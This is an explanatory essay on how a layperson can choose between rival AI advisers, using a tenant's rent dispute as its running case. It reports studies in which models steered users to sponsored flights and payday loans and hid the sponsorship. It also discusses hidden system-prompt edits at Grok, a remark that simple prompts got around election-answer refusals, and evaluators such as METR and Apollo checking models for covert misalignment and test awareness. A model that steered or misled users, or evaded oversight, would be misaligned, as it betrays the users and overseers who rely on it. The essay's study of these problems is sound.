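The ads have also moved closer to the conversation. Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, reports a test of ads that appear while ChatGPT is processing a request. In *Reimagining advertising with AI*, OpenAI announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", chatbots that users can talk to after clicking an ad. A user who talks to one has moved from an adviser partly funded by ads to one sponsored by a seller.

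Operators also have older commercial interests, such as the commission a travel or shopping assistant may earn them on certain sales. A company that sells subscriptions or ads also gains when people come back, which is one reason chatbots flatter their users. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) asks whether a model might slant a political answer towards a party that had paid the company, or towards the views of the company's owners. The example of a paying party is hypothetical, but an owner's company has changed a chatbot's political instructions.

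### Sponsored advice in the laboratory

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the role of a flight-booking assistant. The instructions encouraged but didn't require each model to favour certain airlines. The model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or an unsponsored one at about half the price.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 percent for GPT-5.1, 37 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Because rival systems can respond so differently to the same commercial pressure, this kind of test could help a novice choose between them if someone kept it up to date.

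The models misled users by omission. In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular flight and the model could bring up a sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about prices, times or stopovers, but models that mentioned the alternative failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65 percent of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user wanted, but it did not disclose the sponsorship in nearly every case.

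*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments with 12 models and found a simple defence. Ten models that anyone can download recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9 percent of trials, but only 1 percent when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. The tenant could ask for a table of her options, with the cost and risk of each, before asking which to choose. This may work less well for her, because a legal risk is harder to summarise in a table than the price of a flight.

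Maier and colleagues also told models to promote payday lenders, who make short-term loans at very high interest, and then had a user describe money troubles. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o brought up such loans in all 200 trials. Both models are old, and the instructions in all these experiments came from researchers rather than real advertisers. But lenders would pay to reach people such as a tenant who is behind on her rent.

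### Whether users notice

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one 20 percent of the time. Some participants used a search engine and the rest talked to one of five leading models.

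Afterwards, participants who had noticed any bias named the books they thought the system had promoted. The last column of the table gives the average share of those books that were sponsored, counting zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

| How people chose a book | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
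| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, in neutral language | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Disclosure had little effect. The warning and labels lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by less than six percentage points, which could be due to chance. Only 22 percent of people who talked to the persuading chatbot without labels noticed any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it had promoted.

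The experiment measures steering rather than bad advice. The sponsored books were a random selection, so they were probably as good as the others on average. When the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share of people who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by only about five percentage points. Being steered to the wrong loan would cost a person more than being steered to one of these books.

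*LLMAdBench* (2026) cites earlier research in which people often missed personalised ads in a chatbot's replies and sometimes preferred the replies that didn't disclose them. If users generally respond this way, a ranking based on their votes wouldn't reliably penalise a chatbot for concealing its sponsors.

### Owners and their instructions

The best-documented cases of interference involve Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. In February 2025, its system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that users found the instruction because xAI let the public read the prompt. An xAI co-founder confirmed the change, blamed it on an employee acting without approval, and said the company had reversed it.

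That July, xAI changed the prompt again. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes a new instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Both cases show that one line of hidden text can change which sources an adviser relies on for everyone who uses it, though neither proves that Musk gave the order himself.

However, a slant does not prove an interest. Before the 2026 American midterms, the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races. Grok picked the Republican 92 percent of the time and OpenAI's model picked the Democrat 97 percent of the time, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026). Grok's owner might explain its choices, but OpenAI's model leaned at least as far the other way. A model's training text or its choice of web pages can produce a slant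 that nobody intended.

Grok seems to rely heavily on web pages. Without web access, it refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026).

The percentages also exaggerate what ordinary users would see. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) explains that the researchers used the interface for software developers and told the models to name one candidate without hedging. The consumer apps refused to answer the same question. Tapan Parikh, who led the study, said that simple prompts got around the refusals and produced largely the same picks. Parikh also expects the slant to appear in answers to less direct questions, such as which issues matter most in an election.

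### Who pays the raters

The drug studies are an even closer parallel for people who test AI systems, because these testers also publish findings about products. A well-known case is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI built with OpenAI's money. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, though Epoch AI said the company had agreed not to train on them. The score may have been fair, but before the disclosure readers didn't know there was a conflict of interest to consider.

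Arena also has a conflict of interest, since it ranks models made by some of its paying customers. This may give it a reason to keep rules that those companies all like, such as letting them test unreleased models privately. It has little financial reason to favour any one of them, because they compete with one another.

Many review sites earn a commission when a reader subscribes through one of their links, so a list of the best AI legal assistants may favour paid products over free ones. Wu and colleagues note that American consumer law can treat a ranking as deceptive if it looks objective but secretly depends on payment. A site that discloses its commissions avoids that accusation, but it still has a reason to favour the products that earn it money.

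### When interests don't settle the choice

An interest that both of the tenant's advisers share gives her no reason to prefer either. Goldman observes that rival experts often both have compromising interests. He worries more about a bias that runs through a whole field, because a novice can hardly detect it and it makes agreement within the field less informative. Researchers who compete for funding, for example, might habitually exaggerate to outsiders how strong their evidence is. AI companies all gain if the public believes that chatbots give good legal advice, so if both systems assured the tenant that she didn't need a lawyer, their agreement should reassure her less than it otherwise would.

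A biased adviser can be more accurate than an unbiased one. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing models to serve ads lowered their performance by only about 2 percent on certain benchmarks.

In an invented example, a tenth of people's questions concern something a sponsor sells. A chatbot with sponsors gets 60 percent of those right and 95 percent of the rest, or 91.5 percent overall. A chatbot without sponsors gets 85 percent right on every subject. The tenant should ask the sponsored chatbot about her rent and the one without sponsors about which electric heater to buy. This is consistent with Goldman's rule, which applies only when the novice has no other basis for trust.

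### What a layperson can find out

Goldman thinks facts about interests are often among the easiest for a novice to obtain. The tenant can look up several of these facts without help, though each leaves some uncertainty.

| Fact | Where to look | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who operates the chatbot | The app's terms of use | What instructions the operator gave it |
| Whether her account carries ads | The pricing page | Whether ads affect the answers |
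| Who owns the company | News reports | Whether the owner interferes |
| Whether a review site earns commissions | Its disclosure notice | Whether commissions affect the ranking |
| Who paid for a test | The test maker's report | What the funder saw or controlled |

OpenAI said in February that ChatGPT's Free and Go plans would carry ads and that its Plus and Pro plans would not. Free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day, but doing so wouldn't remove a commercial slant from the model if it had one.

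An ad may also carry no notice. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) quotes an American policy under which advertising counts as deceptive if it misleads people into thinking it is independent. The tenant can't tell when a company has broken that rule, because a hidden ad looks like ordinary advice.

A novice also cannot tell from a single recommendation whether someone paid for it. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of 1,536 chatbot responses to shopping questions, often received different product recommendations when it repeated a request. ChatGPT stated a personal preference in 79 percent of the responses that recommended products, compared with 7 percent for Gemini. If ChatGPT says it prefers a certain heater, that may be chance, and the novice would have to ask many times to see a pattern.

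Hidden instructions are even harder to find. Grok's users caught the instruction about Musk and Trump because they could read the prompt, and the tenant would have had to hear about it from them. Even a public prompt may be incomplete, since Begeek reports that the Convovo researchers found signs of additional, invisible instructions in some requests to Grok. For the tenant's question about the rent, it is probably most useful to know whether either chatbot belongs to her landlord's agent, which she can look up in a few minutes.

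## Whether a layperson can put the signs together

The tenant now has several kinds of evidence about her two systems, and they don't all favour the same one. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023) point out in *Non experts* that Goldman gives no details on how to combine his five sources of evidence. They read him as suggesting a simple strategy of accepting the expert who does best on arguments, agreement, appraisals and track record, and who is not likely to be biased. That works when one adviser does best on every count, but philosophers disagree about how well laypeople can handle harder cases.

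### Anderson's case for ordinary citizens

Citizens in a democracy must judge policies that depend on science they can't check. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, argues that this doesn't threaten democracy as long as they can judge whom to believe. She thinks anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can do this using four kinds of criteria.

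| What to judge | What a layperson can look for |
|---|---|
| Expertise | A place on an eight-step scale, from laypeople up to leaders of the field. Active researchers rank far above people with a doctorate in another science |
| Honesty | Conflicts of interest, faked or selective data, misrepresentation of opponents |
| Responsibility | Avoiding peer review, or repeating a refuted claim without answering the refutation |
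| Consensus | Reviews of published research, surveys of experts, reports by bodies such as national academies |

Anderson illustrates the third kind with a man who denies evolution and says there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading to modern whales, and the man repeats his claim. A layperson can see that repeating the claim doesn't answer the palaeontologist. If the man had replied that two of the animals were reptiles, he would have been wrong, but the layperson couldn't fault him on this criterion.

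Anderson applied the criteria to climate change, using only a simple web search. Through Wikipedia, she found a survey of research papers in which 75 percent accepted or assumed human-caused warming, 25 percent took no position and none rejected it. She concludes that citizens are able to judge such disputes but often are not disposed to. She blames misleading media, social circles that divide along party lines, and people's tendency to distrust experts whose findings conflict with their values.

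Climate change is an easy case because thousands of scientists have worked on it for decades and others have summarised the results. During the Ebola epidemic of the mid-2010s, Ghana's Food and Drugs Authority approved a vaccine trial that the Ghana Academy of Arts and Sciences considered unsafe. Both bodies could call on specialists, so a scale for ranking individuals was little help. Many Ghanaians also relied on local radio rather than the web.

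The criteria fit AI advisers even less well. Chatbots have no degrees to rank. Anderson also values a consensus because it brings together researchers with different evidence and methods, whereas rival chatbots learn from much the same text. Where experts have not reached a consensus, she advises laypeople to suspend judgment. Even if the tenant does so, she still has to decide by Friday whether to pay the rent.

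### Levy's case for giving up

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) agrees that the criteria of Goldman and Anderson pick out reliable experts, but he denies that novices can apply them well in the disputes where they most need help.

He argues that a well-prepared lobbyist can answer objections as smoothly as a scientist, and often more smoothly. Agreement counts only if the experts are suitably independent. But scientists have to rely on one another's work, and it takes knowledge of a field to tell healthy reliance from groupthink. A novice who turns to meta-experts has to decide which of them to trust. Climate sceptics may take industry money, but climate scientists compete for grants, so she must judge which incentive distorts more. Even a track record can mislead, because new brake pads that work well show that the mechanic can fit them but not that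 the old ones needed replacing.

Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when an expert passes judgment in a field outside her own. Levy thinks a novice who judges between experts does something at least as unreliable. On his account, people use the criteria only to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts a university trusts its professors, and someone who trusts a dissident institute trusts its fellows in the same way. If the institution they started out trusting is unreliable, checking credentials carefully won't help.

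Levy's argument is most convincing for long public disputes in which one side works hard to imitate expertise. He says people would already have used any useful criterion to settle such a dispute. This reasoning doesn't hold for two chatbots whose current versions are a few months old. Perhaps nobody has compared them on rulings from the tenant's local court, and she can do that herself.

Goldman's approach also requires less of a novice than Levy suggests. The novice only needs evidence that makes one of the experts more likely to be right, not evidence that settles their dispute, and weak evidence can be enough.

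But Levy is right that the tenant's reasons start from trust. She takes researchers' word for how often rival models share errors, and when she scores the systems against court rulings, she trusts the website that published the rulings. A court's website is a much better starting point than a chatbot's tone, and Levy grants that extending trust in this way has some value.

Psychological research gives each side some support. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo draw on a review by the psychologist Hugo Mercier, who found that people already check whether a claim is plausible, whether the source has been right before, what the majority thinks and what the source stands to gain. So people seem to have the abilities Anderson credits them with. But their lapses are systematic and often follow social or cultural patterns. And if people already use these criteria, reminding them to do so may change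 little.

### A test from the pandemic

The Covid-19 pandemic shows how the criteria work when supposed experts are unreliable. Croce and Marsili argue in *Misplaced trust in expertise* that many people who believed false claims about vaccines still had faith in experts but trusted the wrong ones.

Some of these figures would fail Anderson's test of expertise. Del Bigtree, a prominent anti-vaccine campaigner, is a film and television producer with no medical training. Shiva Ayyadurai, who promoted vitamin C as a cure, has a doctorate in biological engineering but no expertise in virology. Croce and Marsili call Bigtree a fake expert and Ayyadurai a trespasser.

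Croce and Marsili worry more about "rogue experts", who know the field but make claims that the evidence doesn't support. Robert Malone contributed to landmark research on mRNA vaccines, and Luc Montagnier shared a Nobel Prize in medicine, so both would rank near the top of Anderson's scale. Yet Croce and Marsili list them among the scientists who spread misconceptions about Covid-19 vaccines.

Her criterion of consensus does better, since she tells laypeople to follow a consensus even when a few eminent scientists dissent. It was less useful early in the pandemic, when scientists had not yet agreed on many questions. Croce and Marsili add that warning signs were often available, such as Malone's record of refuted claims, but that his followers could dismiss his critics as insiders protecting one another. They chose cases of misplaced trust, so we can't learn from their study how often the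 criteria work.

A chatbot most resembles the trespasser, an expert who gives opinions outside his field. Someone who trusts Claude about rent because it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 makes much the same mistake as someone who trusted an engineer about vaccines, although the engineer's degree at least showed what his field was.

### Three signs with one cause

Suppose the tenant finds system A more impressive than system B, A ranks higher in public votes, and a friend recommends it. All three could be because A writes more pleasantly, in which case they shouldn't count as three separate pieces of evidence. A's explanations may add to the effect. Lack and colleagues cite research in which an apparent explanation raised people's trust even when its content was random.

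The reasoning about copied answers applies to signs too. Suppose, with invented figures, that the more polished of two systems is the better adviser on housing law 60 percent of the time. Each sign points to the more polished system 90 percent of the time, whether or not that system is the better adviser. The tenant starts with no preference between the two.

| Signs that favour A | Chance that A is better, if she treats the signs as independent | Actual chance that A is better |
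|---|---|---|
| One | 58% | 58% |
| Two | 66% | 60% |
| Three | 72% | 60% |
| A very large number | almost 100% | 60% |

The second and third signs make her surer that A is more polished, but they add almost no evidence about its knowledge of housing law. Even if she were certain that A is more polished, her confidence in its knowledge could not exceed 60 percent.

She can look for such overlap by asking what produced each sign. Her friend's praise for A's clear explanations is another report of polish. But if her friend followed A's advice in a dispute over a deposit and the court agreed with it, she has learned about an outcome.

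The result of a test against court rulings also has a different cause from the three overlapping signs. In the earlier example with ten answers from each system, a higher score multiplied the odds that a system was the better one by nearly 4. Combined with the three signs, a higher score raises that probability from 60 to about 85 percent.

### The tenant's decision

By Thursday evening, the tenant might have found that she may withhold the rent according to A, but not according to B.

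| Evidence | What she finds | Answer it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency and confidence | Both sound sure, though she finds A more impressive | Yes, very slightly |
| Agreeableness | Both repeat their answers in new conversations that don't reveal her side | Neither |
| Argument | B objects that A's statute covers only buildings the council has declared unfit. A has no answer, and the text supports B | No |
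| Agreement | A third system sides with A | Yes, slightly |
| Track record | A got nine of ten recent rulings right, and B eight | Yes |
| Public votes | A leads, perhaps because of its polish | Yes, very slightly |
| Test scores | Both pass law exams | Neither |
| Interests | Neither belongs to the landlord's agent | Neither |

More rows support yes than no, but most of the evidence for yes is about which system is better in general, and the better system can be wrong about her rent. If the two are right 90 and 80 percent of the time and err independently, as before, the better one is right in only 69 percent of their disagreements. She is only 85 percent sure that A is the better one, so the chance that A is right about her rent is about 64 percent.

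The unanswered objection bears directly on her question. Suppose a wrong answer is five times as likely as a right one to leave an objection like this unanswered. The chance that she is allowed to withhold the rent then falls from 64 to 26 percent. The third system's yes might multiply the odds by 1.5, raising the chance to 34 percent.

She cannot measure that factor of five. If it were only two, the final figure would be 57 percent, and yes would be the more likely answer. So her belief depends on a number she can only guess, much as Levy would predict.

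Her decision is more secure, because the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Suppose that withholding the rent when she has no right to would cost her $5,000 in legal fees and moving expenses, while paying when she could have withheld it would cost her $300 in extra weeks of cold. She should withhold only if the probability that she may do so is above this threshold:

cost of wrongly withholding ÷ (cost of wrongly withholding + cost of wrongly paying) = 5,000 ÷ 5,300 ≈ 94%

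Both 34 and 57 percent are far below that, so she should pay on Friday. Paying also gives her time, since she can withhold next month's rent if she learns she is allowed to.

She can use the same figures to judge how much effort further advice is worth. If she pays, her expected loss from not knowing the law is 34 percent of $300, or about $100, and at 57 percent it is about $170. Calling a free tenants' advice service is clearly worthwhile, but a $400 consultation with a lawyer is not, unless she expects the dispute to continue.

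What she should do depends on the stakes. If the systems disagree about which electric heater is cheaper to run, she can go with A, since she loses little if A is wrong. If her landlord has already started to evict her, she should speak to a person at once, even if every system gives the same answer.

People may avoid asking a person for reasons other than money. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes eight students who trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI, partly because they feared being judged. Eight is a very small sample, but a tenant who feels embarrassed about her question might well rely on AI for the same reason.

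### How far to defer

If the tenant keeps using A for later questions about her tenancy, she still has to decide what to do when its answers conflict with her own opinion.

According to the pre-emption view, an authority's answer should replace a layperson's own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them. Grundmann holds this view about human experts. For him, treating someone as an authority means deferring to her judgments regardless of one's other reasons. He notes that Jennifer Lackey disagrees and sees experts as advisers whose word carries great weight.

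The main argument for pre-emption is about track records. Suppose A is right 90 percent of the time, the tenant is right 70 percent of the time, and their errors on yes-or-no questions are independent. They would disagree on an average of 34 questions out of 100, and A would be right on 27 of those. If the tenant always followed A, her accuracy would be 90 percent. If she followed her own opinion on a random half of the disagreements, it would fall to 80 percent.

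But instead of choosing at random, she might overrule A only when she has information that it lacks. Lange objects to pre-emption partly because people may have such information, and adds that they may assume a generally accurate system has already taken into account everything they know. He also thinks AI systems lack the signs of failure that people show, such as hesitation. Chatbots now sometimes express doubt, though not always when they should.

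Lange instead proposes a total-evidence view, on which an AI system's answer is one strong reason among others. On this view, a user should defer unless at least one of four conditions holds, in which case she should withhold or revisit her deference. When none holds, she defers as she would under pre-emption, but she still weighs her own reasons so that she can notice when something is wrong.

| Lange's condition for withholding deference | What the tenant can tell |
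|---|---|
| The question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable | She can look for a test on local housing law, but will probably find none |
| Evidence suggests bias or recurring errors | She can spot some in her own tests and in news reports, but will miss many |
| A comparably reliable authority disagrees | She can see the disagreement, but has only rough evidence of who is comparably reliable |
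| She has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider | She knows what she left out, but not always whether it matters in law |

She is better placed to use the last condition than the others. If she remembers an email in which the landlord agreed to a lower rent, she can add it and ask again.

She will find it harder to establish that none of the conditions holds, because there may be a bias she has not noticed. At least two conditions probably apply to the question of the rent, so under Lange's rule she should not simply defer to A. Lange concludes that few current AI systems will easily qualify as authorities.

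*Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) raises two further problems for a layperson who accepts pre-emption. First, expertise covers a whole field, but authority varies from question to question, because it depends on how well founded each answer is. A could be excellent on housing law and still have no authority on broken heating. Second, weighing evidence about a source is in tension with then believing it on its authority. For example, the objection that A failed to answer is both a reason to doubt A and a reason to think that the tenant must pay, so it is unclear whether pre-emption would let her use it.

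### Building reliability into systems and institutions

Levy would solve the problem by changing novices' surroundings rather than by giving them better advice, so that the signs people already respond to indicate reliability more accurately. He compares this to the trade associations and laws that arose when buyers could no longer know every seller personally.

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google, make a detailed proposal of this kind for AI. They want AI systems to show competence in each field, in tests that experts supervise, before wide release. The systems' claims should be open to refutation, which includes stating the conditions under which a conclusion would no longer hold. The systems should also behave as a good inquirer would, for instance by admitting the limits of what they know.

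Institutions would support these properties. Each system would carry a secure credential that could identify its owner and version, and signed records would show where its information came from. The public would help decide how much error is acceptable in fields such as medicine and law, and developers would publicly log important corrections.

Several of these measures would help the tenant. If credentials were tied to a specific version, she could check whether a test result applies to the system on her phone. If A had been required to state when its conclusion would be wrong, it might have mentioned that the statute applies only after the council has declared a building unfit.

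Other parts of the proposal could recreate problems the layperson already has. Marchal and colleagues suggest that when two systems conflict, a third might examine their records and decide between them, but the third could share the errors of one or both. They also acknowledge that people may ignore a complex explanation or trust a system too much because it offers one.

The paper reports no trial of its proposal. Google sells one of the systems that would have to meet the standards, though Marchal and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't set those standards alone. Someone would have to run the tests and check the records, and the tenant could not judge that work herself.

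## Technical vetters: what they do and why others must trust them

The tenant could have a vetter compare her two systems. A vetter, which Goldman calls a "meta-expert", is a person or body that judges advisers for people who can't. Vetting an AI adviser can require knowledge of the subject, skill in testing AI systems, and access to the system and its records, and few people have all three.

### What vetting takes

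A housing lawyer can read an answer about withholding rent and see that it misapplies the statute. To find out which of two systems gives better answers in general, she also has to know how many answers to mark, how to keep the settings constant and how to avoid rulings the models may have memorised. Even then, she can't see the instructions the company gives its chatbot or the records of how it behaves with other users.

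| Question | Subject knowledge | Testing skill | Inside access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this answer about rent right? | Essential | Not needed | Not needed |
| Which system answers better about rent? | Needed to mark the answers | Essential | Helpful |
| Do hidden instructions slant the answers? | Some | Essential | Very helpful |
| Did the model misbehave during training? | Little | Essential | Essential |

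For everyday advice, subject knowledge is the easiest of these to find. Most cities have housing lawyers, though their time is expensive. Testing skill seems rarer, since only a small share of published benchmarks use any statistics to compare models. Inside access is the scarcest, because only the companies can grant it. Money seems to be less of an obstacle, at least for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026.

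Access alone isn't enough. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, points out that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

### Whether knowing about AI helps

In 2025 Daniela Fernandes and colleagues reported an experiment in which 246 people solved logic problems from a law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. Participants overestimated their scores by about four points out of 20. Those with more AI literacy, meaning knowledge of how AI systems work and where they fail, were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately. The experiment did not test whether participants could spot a wrong answer, but it gives no reason to think that AI literacy alone makes someone a good vetter.

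Subject knowledge makes a large difference. In 2023, David Rein and colleagues built GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They gave the questions to people with advanced training in the right field and to equally educated people from other fields. The specialists got 65 percent right, while the others got 34 percent, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on each question. Guessing would have scored 25 percent.

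Those outsiders were not AI specialists, and they answered questions rather than marking a model's answers. But an AI engineer who knows no chemistry is in much the same position. For advice about rent, the tenant should therefore trust a housing lawyer who has marked both systems' answers more than an engineer who has only read them. A lawyer and an engineer working together would be even better.

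Leading models now score higher on GPQA than the specialists who were tested on it. So on the hardest questions, even a specialist may be closer to a novice than to a competent judge of the answers, and may have to rely on outcomes or machine-checked proofs.

### METR inside Anthropic

The best-known vetters of 2026 work inside AI companies. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a six-member team from METR "employee-like access". Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

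Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for such access. Outsiders used to test mostly the finished model, shortly before release. A model can do harm inside the company long before then, and the risk also depends on the company's monitoring, which outsiders can't see. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently.

METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), predates the new access and was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review and did neither. The company had concluded that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody intended was low. The reviewers' best guess was the same, but mainly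 because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

A layperson who compared only the two conclusions would miss what the review added. If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, it could rise with the next model, whereas good safeguards might have kept it low. The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

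In November METR published a much deeper study of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR estimated that the models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

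Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

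Such a table is useful to a novice because she can see that most of the evidence is missing, even though she couldn't interpret data about how a company trains its models. Experts can't check the missing evidence for mistakes either, so anyone who believes the estimate is mostly relying on METR's judgment.

The same access let METR qualify another of Anthropic's conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

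### Whether METR is independent enough

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

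METR's published criticism is some evidence against the worst version of this charge, because a reviewer who wanted only to please Anthropic would be unlikely to call the company's report far from adequate. But a company might tolerate criticism of its reasoning as long as the reviewer accepts its conclusion, and METR has so far agreed, perhaps correctly, that the risks it reviewed were low. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because METR can publish its objections but can't stop Anthropic from releasing a model.

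### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that the company brought in on 16 November.

| Assessor | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring systems |
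| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

The teams have limited time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

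Mowshowitz thinks well of the four choices but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. He also says Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The label "embedded assessor" can therefore cover different jobs, and a reader has to check whom each assessor reports to.

### A panel of cryptographers

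Some vetting needs very little access. In November 2026 an Anthropic model produced new results about lattice cryptography, which protects data with hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers expect lattice cryptography to withstand quantum computers, and two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on it. The most prominent result was a new method of attack that uses quantum computers.

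Anthropic shared the results with several cryptographers on 16 November, and their panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published its verdict two weeks later. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack needs vastly more computation against the two standards than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. However, the attack changes how quickly security would grow if someone scaled the standards up. The panel expects the attack to improve, and advises organisations to keep moving to the new standards and choose the highest security level they can support.

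A layperson could not have got that advice from the papers. Even with a perfect proof that the attack works as described, she would not have known whether to worry about her bank account. The panel needed expertise in cryptography rather than in testing AI models, and it could study the mathematics without seeing the model.

The panel did depend on Anthropic for one piece of evidence that another family of lattice systems is secure, the company's statement that it had found no better attack on them. Other cryptographers can check a published attack, but they can't easily check how hard a company looked for one it didn't find.

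Outsiders can check even less when the discovery is secret. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and have not published the details. Secrecy gives defenders time to act, but the public must rely on the companies and the government for the claim that there is no immediate threat.

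### What these vetters leave out

This work does little to help the tenant choose between her systems. The embedded assessors study whether models are dangerous or escape their developers' control, and the cryptographers judged one set of results. METR's list of its work published since 2023 covers risks, capabilities and safety policy, but not the quality of everyday advice.

METR has also avoided ranking companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. That may have made it easier for rivals to take part.

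### Models that grade models

People can't read millions of answers, so testers often have one AI model mark another's. They give the grading model a question, an answer, some criteria and sometimes the correct answer, and it returns a mark. This is cheap enough that the tenant could do it herself.

In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences between two answers more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But people sometimes prefer the wrong answer, and a grader that matches their preferences will too. In a small test on math problems, GPT-4 misjudged 14 of 20 comparisons, sometimes because a wrong answer misled it about a problem it could solve alone. When it wrote its own solution first, it misjudged only three. The tenant can do the same by asking a third system her question before showing it the other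 two systems' answers.

Goel and colleagues found that graders also favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. This matters when a company uses its own model as a reviewer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude of the company's assessment of the risk from its models. Claude may catch errors that tired employees miss, but Anthropic both built Claude and wrote the report, so Claude's approval should reassure an outsider much less than METR's.

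### The regress

The tenant still has to decide whether to trust whoever vets the two systems. If she needs a second vetter to decide that, she has to decide whether to trust the second, and so on. Philosophers call this a regress, and it can make vetting look pointless.

It isn't pointless if novices are better at choosing vetters than at choosing advisers. Suppose novices find a good vetter 70 percent of the time. Good vetters pick the better of two systems 90 percent of the time, while bad ones do no better than a coin toss. The chance that a novice ends up with the better system is:

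0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

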